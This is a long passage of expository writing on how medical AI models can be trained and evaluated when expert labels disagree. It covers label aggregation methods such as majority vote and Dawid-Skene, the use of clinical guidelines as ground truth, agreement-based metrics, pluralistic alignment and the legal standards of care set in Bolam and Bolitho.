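Another approach is to select decisions rather than people. *Developing and validating a machine learning pharmaceutical therapy recommender system* describes a model that suggests drugs for hospital patients with schizophrenia and related disorders. It gives past prescriptions more weight if measures such as readmission and length of stay suggest that treatment went well. The model can therefore still learn from good decisions by clinicians whose average results are mediocre. However, a short stay may mean either that the drug worked or that the patient was less ill to begin with.

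### Taking one centre's style elsewhere

Hospitals may want to use a model built at another centre, since few have enough data or expertise to build their own. Balagopal and colleagues tested their Dallas model on patients from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Both hospitals used the same national guideline, but Mayo's doctors modified it near the front of the pelvis and treated a smaller area. The model's Dice score fell to about 70 on the Mayo patients, and its outlines, which were acceptable in Dallas, were unacceptable at Mayo.

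Companion models that outlined the bladder and rectum scored 94 and 87.5 on the Mayo patients, so the scans were not the main problem. Those organs are visible, but doctors have to judge which area to treat after surgery, and the judgment the model had learned did not transfer to the Mayo patients.

A modest amount of local data largely fixed the mismatch. Balagopal and colleagues kept the part of the model that processes the scan and trained a new output on 53 Mayo patients. The version adapted to one Mayo physician scored 87.7. Norouzi Kandalan and colleagues adapted their Dallas model to the outside institution's plans with 20 local cases, which reduced its error in the average dose to the target from 6.9% to 1.6%.

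Both studies measured success by agreement with the receiving hospital, so neither shows whether that hospital's patients would have been better or worse off with the Dallas style. A test in the Netherlands gave better evidence on this, because hospitals there share national criteria for breast radiotherapy plans.

The Dutch model came from a hospital in Eindhoven. Kneepkens, Bakx and colleagues had tested the hospital's in-house model on 20 patients in *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* (2022). All four of the hospital's breast radiotherapy specialists accepted the model's plan for 19 patients and the human planner's for 18. But for nine patients they disagreed about whether the model's plan was worse than the planner's, and one specialist never preferred an AI plan. So even a single centre's style covered several opinions about what makes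 a plan good.

In *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning*, Besouw, van Acht and colleagues (2025) applied Eindhoven's planning system to 45 patients from three other Dutch centres. The system predicts how the dose should be distributed, then converts the prediction into a plan that a treatment machine can deliver. With the conversion settings tuned for Eindhoven, 15 of the 45 plans met all the clinical goals, compared with 25 of the centres' own plans.

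The excess dose was small. The criteria allow an average of up to 40.45 Gy (the unit of radiation dose) in the treated area, and the median for the exported plans was 40.5 Gy, about 1% above the prescribed dose. Part of the excess may come from the age of the models rather than the move to a new centre. Kneepkens and colleagues had also seen slightly high doses in Eindhoven, and noted that the hospital had adopted a limit on the average dose after the models were trained. A model that imitates one centre can therefore become outdated even at that centre.

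Besouw and colleagues adjusted the conversion settings by trial and error, without retraining the model. They used three patients from each of the four centres for tuning and tested the result on the remaining 48. This time 28 of the system's plans met all the goals, compared with 30 of the centres' own. The result is encouraging, but the test patients came from the same four centres as the tuning cases, and all four centres used similar techniques. A hospital with different equipment might have to repeat the tuning.

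The national criteria let the researchers measure how far the exported plans fell short. Without such criteria, a hospital that receives another centre's model can measure only how far the model's plans differ from local practice.

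## Should the model imitate a consensus?

The Dutch criteria for radiotherapy plans are a consensus standard that many hospitals accept. A developer can create a consensus for individual cases by combining several experts' answers into one label. This works well when the experts are judging a fact, such as how badly a retina is damaged, and tend to make different mistakes. It works less well when they are choosing between two reasonable treatments. The same answers can also produce different labels, depending on how the developer combines them.

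### Majority vote

The simplest method is to take the most common answer. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* (2023), three senior ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes for retinal damage caused by diabetes, and the researchers used the majority grade as the reference. If all three ophthalmologists chose different grades, the researchers excluded the eye. A model scored against such labels is not tested on some of the hardest cases, although those patients still need a diagnosis.

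Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority voting with consensus reached through discussion. Three retina specialists graded photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Measured against the consensus grades, each specialist alone caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote caught 88.1%. The specialists identified the other 11.9% only through discussion, so a vote would have labelled those eyes too healthy. These figures do not show how many eyes were really diseased, because the consensus was itself the later opinion of the same three people.

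Even a unanimous vote can be wrong if everyone overlooks the same thing. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. GPT-5 then searched the same answers and flagged possible errors in 389 passages that no human annotator had marked. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed these and other doubtful passages, 834 in all, and judged that most contained an error. GPT-5 also missed some errors that people had caught. The reviewers mainly saw suspicious passages, so the error rate in ordinary ones is certainly lower. Still, many wrong statements would have counted as correct in a reference built only from the first annotators' agreement.

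### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives careful and careless experts equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each expert's reliability without knowing the right answers. According to Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the original data came from five anaesthetists who used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

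We need the right answers to identify the reliable doctors, but we can't find those answers without knowing whom to rely on. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each doctor's reliability.

Suppose five doctors classify the same 100 patients as mildly or severely ill. The first step is to accept the majority's answer provisionally for every patient. Doctors A and B match it for 90 patients each, while C, D and E match it for 70 each, so their estimated accuracies are 90% and 70%.

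The second step uses those estimates to reconsider each patient. Take one whom A and B call severe but C, D and E call mild. If the illness is severe, A and B are right and the other three are wrong. If it is mild, it is the other way round. Assume for simplicity that mild and severe illness are equally common, and that each doctor is equally accurate on both. The relative weights are

severe: 0.9² × 0.3³ = 0.02187

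mild: 0.1² × 0.7³ = 0.00343

The probability that the illness is severe is 0.02187 / (0.02187 + 0.00343), or about 86%, so the label changes to severe even though the majority said mild. The method then re-estimates the doctors' accuracy with the new probabilities, recalculates the probabilities for each patient, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The full version has separate error rates for each true condition:

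P(true condition is k | ratings) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, r₁) × θ₂(k, r₂) × …

Here πₖ is how common condition k is, rⱼ is doctor j's rating, and θⱼ(k, r) is how often doctor j gives rating r to patients whose true condition is k. Pullin and colleagues applied the model to five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays of 3,689 teeth. They estimated that four dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth but less good at recognising decay, and that the fifth was the reverse. A finding of decay from the fifth dentist should therefore count for less than one from any of the others.

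*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that developers can estimate every rater's error rate from the ratings alone if there are at least three informative raters and the model's assumptions hold. With only two doctors, their disagreements do not show which one is usually wrong. Developers must also assume that the doctors are right more often than not, because the same ratings would fit equally well if every label were reversed.

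Dawid and Skene's method can recover substantially more true labels than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two using simulated annotators and known true labels. With three annotators per item whose errors depended on the true category, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the labels and a majority vote recovered 79.4%. However, each item in this task had a true label to recover.

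### When the assumptions fail

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each case has one true answer. That is plausible when the question is whether a tooth has decayed, but the best treatment for early prostate cancer may depend on what the patient wants.

Suppose the same five doctors read the files of 100 men with early prostate cancer, and the files don't record the men's wishes. C, D and E recommend surgery for all of them, while A and B recommend monitoring. Starting from the majority vote, the method concludes that surgery is right for every man and that A and B are always wrong. If the hospital hired two more doctors who prefer monitoring, the "true" answer for all 100 men would become monitoring, so in this case the method measures only which group of doctors is larger. Pullin and colleagues say the goal is to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

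Something similar can happen with subjective ratings. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to people's ratings of chatbot conversations and found that the resulting labels diverged from the actual spread of opinion. This does not prove that the raw spread is right, but a developer who wants to preserve differences of opinion should not use a method that treats them as errors.

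The other assumption is that doctors' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. This may not hold for doctors who trained together. Suppose C, D and E learned the same rule, which is right for 80% of patients, while A and B trained elsewhere and are each right 90% of the time, independently. C, D and E always vote together, so they always form the majority. The method's first step therefore estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of A and B at only 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), which ranks the best two doctors last. Further rounds cannot correct this, because an estimated accuracy of 100% leaves no possibility that the three are wrong.

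Three doctors who had the same teacher may agree on a wrong answer, and their ratings would look much like those of doctors who agree because they are right. This makes the problem hard to detect from the ratings alone. It is also hard to avoid for treatment decisions, because doctors in one specialty usually read the same textbooks and attend the same conferences.

### Discussion and senior experts

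Discussion can correct mistakes that no weighting of votes would correct. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study found that dust on the camera lens had produced spots that looked like tiny bulges in the blood vessels, an early sign of disease. They also found that they had been drawing the boundaries between grades in different places, and agreed on more precise definitions. Correcting a misread dust spot makes the label more accurate. The agreed boundaries make labels consistent, but another panel might reasonably draw them elsewhere.

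The better reference also made an improvement in the model easier to see. Sharper images raised the model's AUROC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was judged against the grades agreed in discussion, but improved detection only slightly when it was judged against majority votes. Discussion is expensive, so the team used it for only 3,737 of the development images, to choose between versions of the model, and trained on more than 1.6 million images with cheaper labels. Other developers with a limited budget for experts' time could sensibly do the same.

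Many studies have one senior expert settle disagreements instead. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about patients with a blood cancer. When they differed, a senior haematologist's decision became the reference standard. The researchers excluded questions that both annotators, or the haematologist, declined to answer.

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an adjudicator's label is just another expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. Cecil and Freedman found that when two medical experts adjudicated the same passage, they disagreed 19% of the time, and fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. Those passages were unusually contentious, but so are the cases that reach an adjudicator.

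Repeated discussion can also teach people to agree. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025), two retina fellows graded eyes and a senior specialist resolved their differences each week. After eight meetings, their kappa for disease severity was about 0.9. Kappa measures agreement, so it cannot show whether they became more accurate or learned the senior specialist's standard.

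### Guidelines as ground truth

A guideline is a consensus that a professional society or health authority reaches in advance, usually after reviewing research. Developers can train models on guidelines, have models cite them, or score answers by whether they comply.

Kaul and Khurshid object that guidelines describe general professional standards, not the best treatment for a particular patient. Guidelines use fairly simple decision trees because people have to be able to read and apply them. They also take years to update. An answer based on a guideline can therefore be wrong for a patient, even though following the guideline may give the doctor a defence against a malpractice claim. Departing from a guideline is not in itself malpractice.

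The main example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium, who often didn't take her medicines. These included diltiazem, which can cause swelling; furosemide, which removes excess fluid but lowers potassium; and potassium tablets to replace what she lost. This is a prescribing cascade, in which doctors mistake one drug's side effect for a disease and prescribe another drug to treat it.

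Her physician replaced diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide, and switched another drug to a once-daily version. According to the published case report, both her heart condition and the swelling improved. Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature and guidelines. It described its plan as guideline-directed but raised the furosemide dose and added two more drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical professionals also missed the cascade.

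The case shows how a guideline can lead a model to overlook a patient's prescription history, but not how often this happens. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case when an unusual decision works, and nobody knows how this woman would have done on OpenEvidence's plan.

Drug labels are even less suitable as ground truth, because their legal purpose is to limit what manufacturers may claim. They omit unapproved uses, which account for 30% to 80% of prescriptions in some fields. Kaul and Khurshid tested this with the case of a woman whose recurrent pancreatitis had resolved on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Google's Gemini the drug's label and the checks that one benchmark's developers had designed to verify their questions, and Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they added the case report, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty". It still chose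 "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, which suggests that the original error came from the label rather than from Gemini's reasoning.

The best defense of guidelines is that they contain trial evidence no individual doctor could gather. A doctor sees how a patient does on one treatment, but not how the same patient would have done on another. Many benefits are also too small for one doctor to notice. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies drugs that prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Trials suggest that the drugs cut the risk of a clot by about 46%. At the average risk in the paper's data, 1.3%, that means about six fewer clots per 1,000 patients treated, so a doctor could prescribe the drugs for years without being able to tell whether they worked.

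This is a strong reply for effective care, where a departure from the guideline needs a reason. It is weaker for patients like the 87-year-old, because a guideline may not cover their combination of drugs and missed doses. So a developer might use guidelines to flag recorded decisions for review, without automatically marking departures as errors.

Asking clinicians for their own views may not provide an independent check. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark for which clinicians wrote the grading criteria. They traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions directly to a guideline or similar document. In practice, clinicians follow guidelines far less often. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. Some of the gap may therefore be judgment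 that clinicians use when treating patients but leave out when writing criteria.

### Thresholds inferred from what doctors do

Guidelines can also leave out a number that the decision depends on. The major guidelines recommend clot prevention only for hospital patients at high risk, but Mittman and colleagues found that none defines what probability counts as high.

One solution is to infer the threshold from doctors' collective behaviour. Mittman and colleagues used records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals and estimated each patient's risk of a clot. They then fitted a curve relating risk to treatment and found that half the patients would receive the drugs at a risk of 1.25%. When they asked 214 doctors directly what risk they considered high, the median answer was 5%. A cost-effectiveness analysis gave a threshold of 1.0%.

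The doctors' behaviour was therefore much closer to the economic analysis than their stated opinion was. A developer who used the survey would train a model to treat fewer than 4% of patients. But the inferred threshold of 1.25% only roughly describes what the doctors did. About 61% of the patients received the drugs, although only 26% had a risk above the threshold, so at least a third of all patients received them despite being below it.

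An inferred threshold helps check whether a model would treat many more or fewer patients than doctors currently do, but it does not show that current practice is right. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019) argues that usually no threshold is best everywhere, because the right one depends on the consequences of treatment and the clinical context. If patients differ in how much they fear a clot or a bleed, one average threshold will suit some of them badly.

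### Agreement and accuracy

Whichever consensus developers choose, they usually report how well the model agrees with it. Kaul and Khurshid's recount of 5,105 factuality gradings from HealthBench shows how little this can reveal about accuracy. The same verdicts are possible if GPT-4.1 is 66.2% accurate and the clinicians 87.7%, or if GPT-4.1 is 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. The full breakdown is:

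| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians: no errors | Clinicians split | Both clinicians: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

Neither extreme is likely. Suppose the clinicians were right whenever they agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 would then have been wrong in the 467 cases where it contradicted both of them, but it could have been right or wrong in any of the 1,258 cases where they split. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66% to 91%. Dawid and Skene's method could narrow this range further, but only by assuming that GPT-4.1 and the clinicians make independent errors, which is doubtful if they learned from many of the same sources.

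### Why an expert can score like a coin toss

Disputed labels also make it hard to tell good performers from bad ones. Elangovan and colleagues start from the share of experts who choose the majority answer, *p*. If the majority answer is the reference, another expert from the same pool will score *p* on average, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions will average 50%. The expert's expected lead is therefore 40 percentage points when 90% of experts agree, 10 points when 60% agree, and zero when experts are evenly split.

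High scores also become almost impossible. On 100 questions, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 right if *p* is 0.6 for each question, compared with a 99% chance if *p* is 0.9. A low score may therefore be due to the questions rather than to whoever answered them.

Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using reference labels from five radiologists to compare three other radiologists with AI models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that were reported. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had similar scores, 0.68 and 0.66. But on the X-rays where all five reference radiologists agreed, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35.

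That gap is based on very few patients, since only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Plain accuracy on all 162 was 98% for the radiologists and 91% for Gemini. The results for medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes, are more convincing. On 345 unanimous X-rays, almost half of which showed a device, the radiologists scored 0.98 and Gemini 0.76. On the 50 most disputed X-rays, Gemini scored slightly higher than the radiologists, 0.75 to 0.72.

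The researchers recommend reporting results separately by how much the experts agreed, especially when the overall score is below 80%. They also recommend stating how many cases and experts each group contains. This makes it harder to mistake a weak model for an expert. It can't reveal errors that all the experts share, and it requires several opinions per case, which the Chengdu fertility records lack.

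### Measuring a model against the spread between experts

Another approach is to ask whether the model differs from experts more than they differ from each other. *Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure for this when experts disagree about the truth, and reported that its models outperformed even the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks.

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, developed a similar measure for diagnoses. Seven physicians read 360 medical dialogues and each gave three possible diagnoses per dialogue, as did several language models. In the stricter version of the measure, the score is

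average agreement between model and experts / average agreement between experts

A score above 1 means that the model agrees with the experts more, on average, than they agree with one another. The lenient version divides the model's best agreement with any expert by the worst agreement between any two experts. For example, if most pairs of experts agree 60% of the time but one pair agrees only 30% of the time, a model passes if it agrees with a single expert 35% of the time.

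These ratios are fairer than a raw score because they account for disagreement among the experts, but they still measure agreement rather than accuracy. In the HealthBench table, GPT-4.1 agrees with a clinician 78.5% of the time, and the clinicians agree with each other 75.4% of the time. The ratio is 1.04 whether GPT-4.1 is 66.2% or 100% accurate. In half of Kopanichuk and colleagues' dialogues, the person playing the patient followed a script for a known disease, so there was a correct answer, but the ratio is calculated without it.

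A model can also score above 1 just by always giving the popular answer. Suppose 60% of doctors would choose surgery for each of a group of similar patients and 40% would choose medication. Two doctors picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always recommends surgery agrees with a random doctor 60% of the time, for a ratio of 1.15. It appears closer to the experts than they are to each other, even though it never recommends medication, which 40% of them would choose.

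## Should the model reflect the range of expert opinion?

When 60% of doctors would choose surgery and 40% medication, a consensus label discards the minority opinion. A developer can instead align the model to the whole range of opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect a range of views, which have very different consequences for a patient.

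### Three ways to represent a range

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. For early prostate cancer, such a model might describe both surgery and monitoring and give the case for each.

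A *steerable* model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. If a patient says that avoiding incontinence matters most, the model should recommend what follows from that priority.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 55% of specialists would operate, it recommends surgery 55% of the time.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) builds all three forms from the same parts. One language model comments on a health question as several different personas. For the first form, a main model summarises all the comments, and for the second, it answers using the comment from the most relevant persona. For the third, the system combines the probabilities each persona gives to the possible answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views by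 itself.

Each form has weaknesses. A list of reasonable answers can create false balance if a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow. A distributional model repeats common opinions even when they are harmful, and it requires a definition of the population it represents. For a fertility regimen, that population could be the doctors at one hospital or every specialist in the country.

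The distributional form suits questions about a profession, such as how many surgeons would operate on a certain kind of patient, but it is a poor way to choose a treatment for an individual patient. Suppose specialists split 55 to 45 between surgery and medication, and the model recommends each at those rates. If surgery is better for all these patients, 45 in every 100 get the worse recommendation. If the treatments are equally good, choosing at random benefits nobody. If the right choice depends on the patient's wishes, and 55% of patients want surgery, a random recommendation matches their wishes only about half the time. Asking them would be much better, and the model can still tell them that specialists are split.

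### One model's priorities

Current models rarely vary their recommendations. Chandak and colleagues measured this with ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas. Each offers two options that favour different values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a patient against their will during a psychiatric emergency.

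Twenty-five American physicians answered all 50 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. These figures don't show how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice, because the researchers designed the cases to create conflict and physician reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidate cases.

Twelve language models then answered each case ten times, at a temperature that allows variation. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians (the average correlation was −0.005). When the researchers stopped telling the models to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one option.

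The models' explanations mentioned, on average, 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. The explanations were therefore close to Overton pluralism, but the recommendations nearly always favored the same side.

Chandak and colleagues worry about one model's priorities being applied to very many patients. If doctors split 55 to 45 between two options and decide independently, two of them will disagree 49.5% of the time, so a patient who seeks a second opinion has about an even chance of hearing both options. A patient who asks the same model twice will probably hear the same option both times, and so will everyone else with a similar case. Consistency is not a fault in itself, since a doctor who changed their answer from one day to the next would be adding occasion noise.

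This matters more when the model's priorities are unusual. Chandak and colleagues estimated from the pattern of choices how much weight each decision-maker gave to each value. The physicians as a group gave 43.7% of the weight to patients' wishes, while four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight models were no further from the group than 95% of individual physicians were. The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but a patient whose hospital uses only one model benefits little from that variety.

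The weights are rough. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 remained among the furthest from the physicians, so the finding that some models are outliers seems more reliable than any model's exact profile.

### When emergency doctors disagree

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The options were to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 rated each of 667 cases. On 217 of them, agreement was barely above chance (0.041 on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 means chance). The researchers had selected these cases for their disagreement, so a low figure was inevitable.

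Twelve models answered each of the 217 cases five times. None closely matched the spread of physicians' answers, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. A model's answers would have to move by an average of 0.82 to 0.96 of a level to match the physicians' spread. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because five ratings and five answers per case give only a rough estimate of either spread.

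A triage model probably should not match the spread of expert opinion. Someone whose symptoms divide physicians between "emergency department now" and "see a doctor tomorrow" gains nothing from a model that picks between them at random. Knowing what the decision depends on would help them more, and GPT-5.4 was good at explaining this. The researchers showed it the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify the source of the disagreement and choose a triage level. For 20 of the most disputed cases, a reviewing physician rated its account of the uncertainty 4.75 out of 5 on average. The same physician agreed with the model's chosen level in only ten cases, and with the panel's middle rating in only six. This is only one reviewer's judgment, but it suggests that a model may be able to explain a disagreement well even when nobody can settle it.

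### A set of acceptable decisions

Linzmayer and colleagues let physicians choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. The agreed label was a pair in 170 cases. The researchers left these cases out of their main accuracy score and checked separately whether each model's answer was one of the two levels.

A developer could likewise make the target for treatments a set of acceptable decisions. Any decision in the set counts as correct, regardless of how many experts would choose it first.

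To identify the set of acceptable decisions, a developer has to ask experts which decisions they would accept from a colleague. Suppose eight of ten specialists would choose surgery, one would choose monitoring and one would choose an experimental drug, but nine would accept monitoring from a colleague and only one would accept the drug. The set should then include monitoring but not the drug, even though the same number of specialists would choose each. Recorded decisions cannot reveal this difference because they contain only what each doctor chose.

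Small panels can also miss acceptable options. If 20% of specialists would accept a treatment, there is a 33% chance that none of five randomly chosen specialists would (0.8⁵).

Giving the same reward to every decision in a set of acceptable ones removes reinforcement learning's pressure towards the majority's choice. With the usual penalty for moving away from the imitation model, acceptable treatments keep the relative frequencies they had in that model, and unacceptable ones become rarer. But the model then can't learn from the reward which acceptable treatment to recommend.

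A study of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues, shows how wide the range of expert opinion can be. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids or drugs called vasopressors, and may later have to remove excess fluid. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that fluid can build up in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and guidelines cannot specify the best balance of treatments for every patient.

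In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five experienced specialists rated every option for six complex cases, from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). Each case had 14 to 16 options, of which one to four received the top score and counted as optimal. The panel rated at least three options in each case as somewhat likely to help.

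The researchers then gave the cases to 228 critical care physicians. Without AI advice, the physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and they chose an optimal one only 47.1% of the time. The panel often judged more than one treatment optimal, but far fewer than the physicians chose. A model that reproduced the physicians' full range of choices would often recommend treatments that the panel considered second-best or worse.

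The study also tested whether showing physicians several options helps. Physicians who saw one AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw two or three options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Only the difference between 56.3% and 42.9% was statistically significant, and no group differed significantly from unaided physicians. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

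The options in this test came from a model whose single recommendation was optimal only 31.8% of the time in these cases, so the test doesn't show how doctors would respond to an expert-approved set. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a list will help doctors more than one clear suggestion that they can adjust.

### How courts treat divided experts

Courts often have to decide whether a doctor was negligent or simply made a choice that other doctors would not have made. Under the English test from *Bolam* (1957), explained in Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat?* (2023), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that "a responsible body of medical opinion" accepts as proper, even if that body is a minority.

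The House of Lords' *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a two-year-old boy who suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. The doctor had not come when called, and the court had to decide whether she would have been negligent if she had come but not intubated him (put a tube into his windpipe to keep him breathing). According to Timms Solicitors' *Bolitho Test*, five experts said that any competent doctor would have intubated him, and three disagreed. The trial judge found one of the three especially impressive and declined to replace the experts' views with his own, and the Lords agreed. A majority vote of the same eight experts would have labelled a decision not to intubate as wrong.

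The Lords also allowed judges to reject a body of opinion that is not "reasonable or responsible", a phrase that isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes from the judgment. Experts must be able to defend their reasons, and their opinion must withstand logical analysis, though it will rarely fail to do so, according to a summary from PolyU, a university in Hong Kong.

Some American states have a similar rule, the "two schools of thought" doctrine. In Pennsylvania, it protects a doctor who follows an approach that a considerable number of respected specialists support, even if others prefer a different one. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, cites a 1953 case under Pennsylvania law in which the court would not let a jury settle "a medical question upon which the doctors are divided". But LSU Law Center explains that American jurors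 may decide that the minority's standard is the proper one and that a doctor who followed the majority was negligent.

In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence courts, revised its standard for medical negligence. Kaye and Appelbaum (2025), in *Medical Malpractice*, describe the change as a move away from customary practice. Under the new standard, care is judged by whether comparable providers in comparable conditions would regard it as competent. If members of a profession hold strongly opposing views, the court considers what similar professionals across the country would regard as competent.

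This is close to asking specialists what they would accept from a colleague. It is also easier to answer than a question about custom because, as Peters points out, expert witnesses often cannot know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) lists the resources available to the doctor among the relevant circumstances, so the same decision may be acceptable at one clinic and negligent at another. The standard takes effect only where states adopt it, and the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

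### Bad practice inside the set

A set can include a bad treatment if enough doctors accept it. Most panels in the 1930s would have accepted routine tonsillectomy. Peters, who advised the drafters of the new American standard, cites radical mastectomy, an extensive, disfiguring operation for breast cancer. Oncologists were so sure of its benefits that they prevented trials for decades, while thousands of women had an operation Peters calls worthless. He quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that measuring what practitioners do and making it the standard risks "installing an inappropriate practice as the standard of care". A developer who builds the set from health records takes the same risk.

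*Bolitho* offers a partial answer by requiring reasons as well as expert support. A developer could ask experts to justify each option and remove the options that have no coherent defence. But a coherent argument can start from a false belief. For example, removing infected tonsils would have made sense if they really had spread disease through the body.

So the options also need to be checked against evidence. Under the new American standard, doctors cannot defend deficient care by showing that many other doctors give equally deficient care. Kaye and Appelbaum illustrate this with an older case, *Osheroff v. Chestnut Lodge*. A severely depressed man received months of psychotherapy without improving, and his doctors allegedly never offered him medication, despite extensive evidence that it worked. He sued, and the case was settled after an arbitration finding in his favour. Evidence can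 add options as well as remove them. Kaye and Appelbaum suggest that intravenous ketamine might be reasonable for depression that has resisted other treatments, although it is not yet standard.

Negligence law also sets only a minimum standard. Doctors can meet it with below-average skill, and a model could meet it while always recommending the worst of the acceptable treatments. The developer therefore has to choose how strictly to define the set of acceptable treatments. In the sepsis study, including every treatment the panel thought likely to help would have produced a larger set than including only those with the top score.

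### Disagreement as a reason for a trial

Research ethics treats some expert disagreements as questions for trials to answer. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that doctors may ethically assign patients to treatments at random when the expert community honestly disagrees about which is better, a state he called clinical equipoise. An individual doctor can prefer one treatment and still enrol patients, as long as the doctor recognises that informed colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also have a realistic chance of settling the question.

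A 55 to 45 split among experts can justify choosing a treatment at random, but only in a trial, where patients consent to it and researchers compare the results to improve care for later patients. A model that samples from expert opinion also chooses treatment at random, but without the patients' consent and without anyone learning from the results.

Equipoise is also a reason to preserve disagreement. If every hospital used a model that recommended surgery, doctors might gradually lose experience with medication and interest in testing it. Radical mastectomy lasted as long as it did partly because too few doctors doubted it.

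### Who chooses within the set

When the choice between acceptable treatments makes little difference to the patient, a clinic can reasonably follow its own routine. In preference-sensitive care, where the options have different advantages and drawbacks, the patient should choose.

British law already divides the decision in this way. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient who had chest pains, because in her professional judgment they were not appropriate. The same court held that the *Bolam* test, as qualified by *Bolitho*, determines which alternatives are reasonable. Benyounes (2023) summarises the result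 as a duty to offer all "reasonable" treatments but not all "possible" ones. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) notes that doctors also cannot mention only the treatment they prefer.

A model could follow the same order by identifying the treatments that experts can defend, explaining how they differ, and then recommending the one that best fits what the patient wants. That works only if the patient's wishes affect the recommendation.

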